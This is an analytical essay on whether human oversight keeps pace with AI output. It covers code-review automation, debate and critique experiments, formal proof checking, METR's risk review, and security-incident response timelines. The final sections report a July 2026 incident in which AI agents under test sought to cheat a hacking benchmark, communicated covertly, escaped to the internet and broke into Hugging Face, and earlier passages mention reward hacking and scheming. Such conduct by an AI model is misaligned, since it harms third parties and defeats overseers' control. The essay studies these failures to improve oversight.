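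Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from P25 to P50. Adams and colleagues say that safety remained stable and that RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes. They don't give the earlier approval rate, so the gain is unknown. The reported safety rates cover all 535,290 changes, which could hide worse results among the riskier changes that the new threshold let in.

### What a "330%" reduction means

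Adams and colleagues write that RADAR reduces the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%". A time cannot fall by more than 100%, so the figure must mean something else. Two readings are plausible, but the paper gives no times in hours from which to calculate the real reduction.

| Reading | If RADAR takes 1 hour, human review takes | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Human-reviewed changes take 330% longer | 4.3 hours | 77% |
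| Human-reviewed changes take 330% as long | 3.3 hours | 70% |

The time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by much less, 35% at the median. If human-reviewed changes take 4.3 hours in total and RADAR's take one, RADAR's review time, which is part of that total, is at most one hour. RADAR's review time is 65% of human review time, so human review takes at most about 1.5 hours. Faster review therefore accounts for at most about half an hour of the 3.3 hours saved. This is only a rough guide, because medians don't add up the way averages do, but most of the saving seems to come from outside review. For instance, simple changes may need fewer corrections, which would make them quicker to close under any system.

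RADAR can still reduce human reviewers' work, though perhaps by less than the share of changes it handles. Suppose a team receives 60 simple changes that take ten minutes each to review and 40 difficult ones that take an hour each. If RADAR handles all the simple ones, the team has 60% fewer changes to review but only 20% less work. The average time per human review also rises from 30 minutes to an hour, although no individual review takes longer.

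## Whether human oversight can keep pace with model outputs

Meta's RADAR passes risky changes to a human reviewer, which adds safety only if the reviewer can judge them. AI systems also write proofs, research reports and safety analyses that few people could assess in a day, or at all. Researchers have proposed several methods of scalable oversight, which are meant to let people judge AI outputs they could not reliably judge unaided. Most of the evidence on these methods concerns the accuracy of people's judgments, with much less on their speed.

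### The assumption that checking is easier

Scalable oversight assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand may require trying all 23 primes up to 83, but checking that the factors are 83 and 97 takes only one multiplication.

Computer scientists study this difference using two classes of problems, P and NP. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are not in P, which would mean that checking a solution is sometimes fundamentally easier than finding one. Reddy and Karmakar liken the advantage of checkers over producers to "the P-versus-NP gap", and say it is the only benefit that people who want better verifiers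 can get without giving something up.

Some recent results in mathematics fit the analogy. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about maps built from polynomials. Liu reports that others verified it within a day using Isabelle, a program similar to Lean. The counterexample is an explicit formula, so they only had to confirm that one quantity calculated from it is constant and that it sends two different points to the same place. A month later Alpöge posted a 108-page argument that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which settles a question from 1947. Someone soon formalised that proof in Lean, but when Liu wrote in November, experts were still examining the construction, which they called plausible.

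The theory of P and NP cannot predict how long a particular check will take, because it describes only how computing time grows as problems get larger. A check that counts as quick in theory could still take a person years. The theory also assumes that the producer supplies something a fixed procedure can test. For example, an input that crashes a program proves that it has a bug, but no single input can show that a program is free of bugs. Nobody has a fixed procedure for judging questions such as whether a research plan is promising.

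Another difficulty is that AI systems can produce work faster than people can check it. Suppose an expert would need ten hours to write a report and one hour to check it. If an AI system writes the report in six minutes, the expert's check takes ten times as long as the writing did, even though the expert can check the report ten times faster than they could write it.

The assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing a correct one can also be true alongside Brandolini's law, which says that refuting a false claim takes more effort than inventing it. Inventing a claim is quick because it doesn't have to be right. People who check AI output face both situations, since the same system may produce a difficult correct answer and a plausible error with equal effort.

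### How critique, debate and AI graders work

Dario Amodei and colleagues described scalable oversight as an open problem in 2016. Three proposals followed in 2018. Paul Christiano and colleagues suggested that a person could answer a hard question by giving parts of it to AI assistants. Jan Leike and colleagues proposed training AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate before a human judge. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues studied models that criticise their own answers.

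In a critique, a model lists specific faults in an answer, and a person checks whether those faults are real. In the earlier example, checking an answer with twenty claims took an hour. If the model objects to three claims and the person checks only those, the work takes nine minutes, but the person has to trust that the other seventeen are correct. If the person checks them as well, the critique saves no time, although it may still reveal an error that the person would have missed.

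Stronger models don't automatically make critique more reliable. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. Reddy and Karmakar cite 2024 research by Kirchner and colleagues, who trained models to convince a weaker verifier and found that people could check the resulting reasoning more easily.

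A debate gives the critic an opponent:

1. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question.
2. Each points to what it considers the weakest part of the other's case.
3. The other system defends that part or gives it up.
4. The dispute narrows until a person can settle what is left.

Debate can, in principle, save a judge a great deal of time. Suppose a report has ten sections, each with ten claims, and each claim relies on ten sources. At three minutes per source, checking all 1,000 would take 50 hours. In a debate, the system arguing against the report identifies the section, claim and source it disputes, and the judge checks only that source.

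Debate works only if the opponent finds the worst error and the judge can recognise it. Some arguments are unsound even though nobody can easily find the flaw. If one step of a 100-step argument is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too, but a judge who checks one step at random will miss the error 99 times in 100. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate meant to reduce this problem.

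An AI grader replaces human judgment of each output, and people check only a sample of its verdicts. If the grader is right about 90% of the time, they need to check about 380 verdicts to measure its accuracy to within three percentage points. At three minutes each, that takes 19 hours, and the grader can then judge a million more outputs without them. But the measurement holds only for outputs like those in the sample, and training a system to score well with the grader can change its outputs.

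### What experiments with judges have found

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of debate with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited people online and analysed 507 decisions across five experiments. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between a true statement and a false one, read arguments about them by Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. In the debates, two copies of the model each defended one of the statements. In the comparison group, a single copy, acting as a consultant, defended one statement, which was false half the time.

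About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The researchers arranged this to see whether debate could change people's minds in the right direction.

| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant defends one statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
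| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements from plain debate and both kinds of voting were statistically significant, but the changes in the other two rows were not. Judges who read a debate were still wrong 42% of the time, when random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Debate clearly corrected some false beliefs, but this experiment doesn't show that it made people reliable.

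Verdicts were more accurate when the judges were confident. Among judges who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate, 75% were right, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. If a company accepted only such verdicts on 1,000 items, it would accept 276, about 69 of them wrong, and would need another way to check the remaining 724.

These results are about accuracy and leave speed largely untested. Each debate could run to 600 words, which takes about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The judges had already answered once before reading it, so the debate added to their work. For an answer with twenty disputed claims, a debate on each would add about 50 minutes. A test of speed would have to give one group of judges a debate and another group, say, a search engine, allow both the same time, and compare how many verdicts each group got right.

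In some groups, judges discussed the question for three to ten minutes after the debate, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Collecting votes without a discussion would have been faster and apparently no less accurate. But any vote still takes several people's time for a single verdict, which leaves less time to check other outputs.

A harder test for an oversight method is whether it helps people more than simply asking a good model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) made this comparison in two studies. Its baseline was "open consultancy", in which the model recommends whichever answer it considers correct instead of defending an assigned one. Overall, human judges were no more accurate with the forms of assistance the researchers designed than with open consultancy. The researchers also knew of no published test in which any scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy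 with human judges and a modern frontier model. Their own methods were simple and covered only questions with two possible answers, so better methods may still succeed.

The choice of comparison matters because a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. If a model recommends the right answer 90% of the time, a person who always agrees is also right 90% of the time and spends no time checking. Oversight is then useful only if it catches some of the remaining 10% without overturning too many good answers. Suppose a person reviews 1,000 recommendations and notices half of the 100 bad ones. If the person also wrongly rejects 6% of the 900 good ones, the review corrects 50 errors and adds 54.

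Earlier research on debate also had mixed results, as Carro and colleagues recount. In experiments from 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. In later experiments, debate did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when debaters lacked that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly. Elasky and colleagues concluded in 2026 that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

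### AI systems as judges

If AI systems could judge debates or grade research as well as people, human reading speed would matter much less. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and for most other models the change was too small to rule out chance. Unlike people, the larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, which left fewer errors for debate to correct.

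*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is more optimistic, but it uses debate for a different purpose, to train the stronger model. A weak AI judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and its verdict serves as the reward. This training involves far too many answers for people to judge. Carro and colleagues cite two encouraging studies from 2026. In one, training with debate made a model less likely to earn rewards without doing the task properly than training with an ordinary AI grader did. In the other, it improved mathematical reasoning, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

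Progress in AI improves both the models that produce outputs and the models that check them. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given difference in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the overseen model became stronger.

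Judging research may be harder than judging facts. In *Tampered ML* (2026), AI graders compared two proposals for a machine-learning experiment that were identical except for one planted flaw. Frontier models missed the flaw in many pairs, and their verdicts also depended on which proposal came first. Reviewers have a harder task in practice, because a real proposal may have several flaws and doesn't come with a corrected copy. A user could run each comparison in both orders and send contradictory verdicts to a person. This would double the computation and remove some errors, but it would not help when the grader misses the flaw both times.

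### A proof that machines checked in a day

Formal proofs avoid most of these problems. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A person could do this check in theory, but it has so many steps that people leave it to computers.

The best example so far is Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day after its release in November 2026 and listed four conditions that it had met.

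| Condition | How the communities confirmed it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis | experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it |
| The code compiles | dozens of people compiled it and got the same file |
| The code proves that statement and not another | two independent tools compared the statements |
| The proof is valid | several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

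Only the first condition called for human judgment. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement about twenty months before the proof appeared. The statement is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. According to the statement, every number at which the function is zero has a real part of exactly ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. An expert can compare the formal statement with a textbook in minutes.

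The fourth condition also depended on earlier work. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that during 2026, AI models became good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more people to write checkers, since a bug in one would probably not affect the others. There are now 36. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, which was ready just in time for the Riemann hypothesis.

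Computing capacity also limited the speed of checking. Sutherland reported that faster checkers had accepted the exported proof by the evening of the release, but Lean's own kernel was still running because it could not divide the work among processors. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes the author's attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the check had to wait until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores.

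Machine checking also requires the producer to release every part of the proof. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines, a small fraction of the Riemann proof's length. When Liu wrote later that month, nobody had independently checked the Navier–Stokes proof, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released its numerical part.

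### Understanding takes longer

Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that checking an important new proof usually takes months. During that time mathematicians also learn how the proof works. With the Riemann hypothesis, they knew the proof was correct before they understood it. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

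One person could hardly read the whole proof. Alpöge first said it would run to more than 250,000 pages in ordinary prose, then said this was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives 60,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, that would take one reader about five working years.

Mathematicians are using AI to shorten that time. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide written with three AI tools. It grew from 164 pages the day after the release to 265 pages a day later. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it traces back to thirteen simpler hypotheses without fully proving any of them. The Lean code contains the missing proofs, but nobody has yet rewritten them so that people can follow them. On November 25 a 76,000-line version of the proof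 appeared, which Rubinstein also confirmed. It is more than 200 times shorter than the original, which could help human readers a great deal, though it made little difference to the machines.

Understanding can also come fairly quickly when experts concentrate on one result. OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October included a proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and human experts had already worked through it by October 19, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). They could not give the other manuscripts the same attention. About half of the 722 were unverified when OpenAI released them, and within days it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen, as Liu recounts. Terence Tao argued in a lecture that summer that mathematics should give less credit for being first to prove something and more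 for explaining, reviewing and simplifying proofs.

Whether people need to understand a proof before using it depends on what they use it for. Miller's test, a method for recognising prime numbers, never makes a mistake if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. Once the hypothesis is proved, programmers can rely on the test without understanding the proof. A mathematician who wants to adapt the proof's method to another problem has to wait for an explanation.

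### A proof is only as good as its specification

The statement in the code isn't always the one people care about. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean allows the numbers to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Trying to prove a false statement by mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists correctly, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that deletes every item and returns an empty list satisfies this specification. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

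Readers of AI-generated proofs have to check whether the accompanying Lean code covers the paper's main theorem. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state that theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary of the result. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the full result, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have thought it did.

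A statement can itself be slow to check if, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, it needs definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is one of the longest in mathematics. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. When the Xena post was written, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Checking them at 100 lines an hour would take about 56 hours. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

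Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4 had taken people 20 person-years, but the comparison is loose because that proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, while the new proofs cover selected properties.

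One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is a far stronger guarantee than ordinary testing gives, because testing tries only some of those inputs. But the proof doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once, and a program without memory errors can still give wrong answers. People have to decide whether these limits are acceptable for their own use. If an expert needed a day per library to decide, all 123 would take about six months of working days, even if a computer checked every proof in an afternoon.

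Formal verification moves human work from checking outputs to writing specifications. This saves the most time when one specification serves many outputs. Once experts agreed on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a computer could check a thousand attempted proofs against it without further human work. But a company that asks an AI system for a different program every day needs a new specification every day.

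### Research judgments that stay difficult

Many outputs cannot be given a precise specification. Reddy and Karmakar give the example of a claim that a drug target is promising, which nobody knows how to translate into a form that a proof checker can verify. They also warn that insisting on checkable formats may exclude sound ideas that are hard to formalise, which they call a "legibility tax".

Safety research contains many such judgments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers an AI system that researches whether the next, more capable system is safe. Critique, debate and similar methods would divide this work into smaller questions, such as how much an experiment on a specially built test model reveals about whether the new system is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Experts may disagree about the smaller question as much as about the original one, and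 a mistake could invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment.

The paper points out that the 2018 proposals assume one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. Dividing a task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but the paper considers it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. If the parts are no easier, dividing the task only creates more judgments to make. A safety assessment that splits into 40 such questions, each taking an expert half a day, would need 20 days of expert time.

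### Results that take months to arrive

Some checks have to wait for events, however good the checker's tools are. An AI system can plan a five-year research programme in an hour, but nobody will know for years whether the plan was good. Experts can spot obvious faults early, and the research team can set milestones and stop if the project misses them. These measures limit the loss from a bad plan, but they don't make the final outcome known any sooner.

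Checking a model's conduct over long periods is also slow. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that a model will cause a serious incident less than once a year on average. If incidents happen at random, the developer has to observe the model for three years without one. Running 100 copies at once would reduce this to 11 days. But extra copies don't remove the need for long observation if the problem appears only after a model has worked on the same project for months. The developer may have replaced the model by the time the problem appears.

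Overseers also must be able to tell what a model is doing by observing it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming more difficult to oversee.

Weak evidence can limit what even a completed review can establish. In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to align the models. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

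METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, so the absence of alarming findings was only weak evidence of safety. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Even if METR had finished in a week, it would have had the same doubts, because it lacked evidence that could distinguish a safe model from one with undiscovered problems. The delay was still a disadvantage. METR's conclusion relied on what the July models could not do, so it becomes less reassuring with each more capable model that Anthropic releases.

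## Where time is lost in responding to security incidents

Someone reviewing a risk report can ask for more evidence before reaching a verdict, but a security team facing an intruder often has to act without enough, because the intruder keeps doing harm while the team investigates.

A response has four stages:

1. Detection: a person or program notices a sign of trouble.
2. Confirmation: the team works out whether the sign is an attack and how serious it is.
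3. Containment: the team cuts off the intruder's access.
4. Repair: the team fixes the flaw, replaces stolen passwords and rebuilds damaged systems.

Harm continues until the team contains the incident, so a delay in any of the first three stages adds to the harm. A slow repair mainly reduces usefulness, because people have to wait for their systems to come back. It also reduces safety if the team restores a system before closing the flaw that let the intruder in.

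The stage that limits the outcome depends on the intruder. The times below are invented.

| | Spy who quietly copies files | Gang that encrypts files for ransom |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 14 days | 1 hour |
| Confirmation | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Containment | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Time saved if confirmation were instant | 1.5% | 71% |

Confirming incidents faster would help a company worried about ransomware gangs more than any other improvement would, but it would barely help one worried about spies.

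### How the time to exploit can be negative

Mandiant, a security consultancy owned by Google, investigates break-ins at other organisations. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. It reports that attackers began using a flaw, on average, a week before its maker released a fix (a mean time to exploit of −7 days).

The mean can be negative because time is measured from the release of the fix. Suppose attackers first use two flaws 60 and 20 days before the fix, and three others 5, 10 and 30 days after it. The mean is −7 days, although attackers used most of the flaws only after a fix existed. A few flaws that attackers exploit in secret for months can lower the mean a lot.

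*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Attackers were using a flaw in Oracle's business software by August 9, 2025, weeks before Oracle released a fix, and there were suspicious signs as early as July 10. A flaw that attackers use before a fix is available is called a zero-day. Google counted 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, so the negative mean doesn't reflect a sudden surge in zero-days.

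Kutscher doesn't specify which flaws the −7 days covers, but it can include only exploited flaws, since the others have no time-to-exploit to measure. Most recorded flaws were never exploited, so the figure doesn't mean that the typical flaw is already under attack when its fix appears.

Installing fixes quickly still helps. In the example with five flaws, a company that installs every fix within three days is protected against three of them before the first attack. It may also install the other two fixes before it is attacked itself, because the example measures time to the first attack anywhere. But companies attacked before a fix exists have to rely on detection and containment.

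### Two weeks to detect, 22 seconds to hand over

In Mandiant's investigations, the median time from a break-in to its detection rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. Kutscher thinks this probably reflects attackers' growing skill at avoiding detection. A change in the mix of cases can also raise the median, even if companies are no slower at detecting any kind of intruder. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get hired as IT workers under false identities, so more of these cases in a year would raise the overall figure.

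Companies did get better at detecting incidents themselves. They found the first evidence in 52% of cases, up from 43%, and heard about the rest from someone outside.

Late detection also makes confirmation harder. Many companies keep activity logs for only 90 days. If such a company finds a spy 122 days after the break-in, it has already deleted the records of the first month, which would have shown how the spy got in. It might then fix the wrong flaw. Kutscher mentions one kind of malware that stayed in networks for nearly 400 days.

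Criminals have meanwhile become much faster at handing over access to the systems they break into. Some groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which may demand a ransom. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the second group can start work at once.

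After the hand-off at 22 seconds, the second group still has to find valuable files and copy or encrypt them before the damage is done. But the faster hand-off removes a period in which defenders could act with little effort. A team that took four hours to examine a minor malware alert would have finished before the hand-off in most cases in 2022, but usually after it in 2025.

Kutscher therefore advises teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. This works only if the alerts are accurate enough, because a team that treats every false alarm as an emergency soon falls behind.

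### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

Mandiant does not attribute these figures to AI. Kutscher writes that it does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". Attackers did use AI, for example in malware that queried a language model while running, but most successful break-ins still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It judged that good security practice would have prevented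 nearly all the attacks it had seen.

If that is right, many organisations would gain more from basic precautions than from a faster response. Precautions act before any harm starts, so the attacker's speed matters less. But when attacks are cheap and persistent, every organisation faces more of them. A company that stops 99% of attempts will have one break-in to handle after 100 attempts and ten after 1,000, and its response team may not have grown.

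### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

AI also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do, but finding a flaw protects nobody until maintainers write a fix and users install it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted the AI-discovered flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed and reported another 4,866 to maintainers.

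Only about 4% of these flaws were marked as fixed. The final share could be higher, since some reports may be recent and some fixes may not have reached the ledger. But the figure suggests that repair, rather than discovery, now limits how much the search improves safety. Finding another 5,000 flaws would add to the maintainers' queue, as reports have at curl, but wouldn't make users safer until the flaws were fixed.

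Most flaws never lead to an attack, so it matters which ones maintainers fix first. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. That share has held steady, so the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, to about 1,400 so far in 2026.

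Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws to fix, attackers will eventually exploit 14 of them, and the company can fix ten a day.

| Order of work | Average wait for the 14 dangerous flaws |
|---|---|
| Random | 50 days |
| Random, at twice the speed | 25 days |
| Ranked, with all 14 among the first 100 | 5 days |
| Ranked, with 11 of the 14 among the first 100 | 16 days |

Even the ranking that misplaces three dangerous flaws shortens the average wait more than doubling the speed does. But those three flaws wait an average of 55 days, and an attacker could use any one of them. A company that both doubled its speed and ranked all 14 correctly would cut the average wait to two and a half days.

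Ranking flaws well is hard. The people who report flaws tend to exaggerate their severity, as curl's maintainers found, and evidence that attackers are using a flaw may come only after the first victims. Attackers also have a reason to look for the kinds of flaw that defenders always leave until last.

### The July 2026 incident, from first alert to disclosure

An incident in July 2026 shows how the stages can go wrong even when the monitoring works. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In a study for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 of them had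 joined the attack.

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI receives an alert, traces it to an ExploitGym run and lets the run continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of an internal service and shuts the service down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
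| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 13 | The agents' last recorded action in the attack |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | OpenAI receives another alert and starts to stop the evaluation |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect the two investigations |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

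Accounts of the incident give different starting dates because they count from different events. Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), runs from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, about four and a half days. For the first two days, the agents were mostly preparing the attack from outside. OpenAI dates the first leak of secrets from Hugging Face's systems to 04:38 on July 11, so Hugging Face had about 58 hours after that in which it could have cut the attack short.

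### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its program that uses language models to sort security alerts linked several signals and flagged the break-in, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests it did so around Monday, July 13. The agents had broken in on the Saturday before.

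The weekend mattered because the agents worked quickly. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to gaining administrative control over several groups of machines. They had that control by early Sunday, more than a day before their last recorded action. A response on Monday would therefore have been too late to prevent this access, though it could still limit how they used it.

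Hugging Face seems to have lost this time at the confirmation stage. Several of its monitoring systems produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were not ranked high enough, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the Italian technology company noze. More sensors would not have solved this problem. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

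It is less clear how much of the attack the containment stopped. According to noze, the last action came after Hugging Face had cut off network access. But recorded actions had already fallen from 7,677 on Saturday to 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons they could not determine. If those runs had continued, they might have done much more damage before the same response took effect.

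After containment, Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had done. It had records of more than 17,000 actions. At a minute per action, one person would need over seven working weeks to review them. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the records and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

A false alarm in another company's safeguards delayed Hugging Face's analysis of the attack. The commercial models it tried first would not process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines, and now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

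### What OpenAI saw and did not stop

OpenAI had earlier chances to prevent the attack. Around May 26, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, responders investigated an alert and linked it to agents using an internal service to communicate. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

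On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to that service. They took it offline the same day, rebuilt it and told its developer about the flaw on July 6. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents reached the public internet just after midnight UTC on July 8. OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about without fully confirming what the agents were doing. Responders had seen the message board on June 27, but the leaders of the response did not yet know about it or understand its importance.

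Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. They are easier to recognise in hindsight, because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert from one is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. Still, slow detection does not explain the decision to continue, since the June alert came within about a day of the agents first gaining administrator access. OpenAI took another 23 days to recognise that its agents had attacked another company.

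The alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19 led to a faster response, but agents already had extensive access to OpenAI's own systems. Responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a machine. OpenAI says this activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but some of the agents used access keys that earlier agents had left behind.

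Containment continued after OpenAI stopped the evaluation. OpenAI blocked all new ExploitGym runs by July 20, reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the models in question, and then found one more version to shut down on July 29. It is now building tools that can stop every evaluation of a given type at once.

### Two investigations of one attack

For several days the two companies investigated the same attack without knowing it. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On July 20 OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server.

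Each company had information that could have helped the other. If they had compared evidence on July 17, they might have made the connection three days earlier. This would not have protected Hugging Face, which had already contained the attack, but OpenAI might have stopped the evaluation before the events of July 19. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21 that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its systems when the two teams connected.

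June 27, July 5, July 11 and July 19 all fell on weekends. Neither company has published how many people were on duty, so the dates don't prove that staffing caused the delays. But AI agents work at the same speed every day, while most companies have fewer people available to confirm an alert on weekends.

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI tested the claim after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and responders had let the run continue after the alert on June 27.

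### Reporting deadlines in the EU and California

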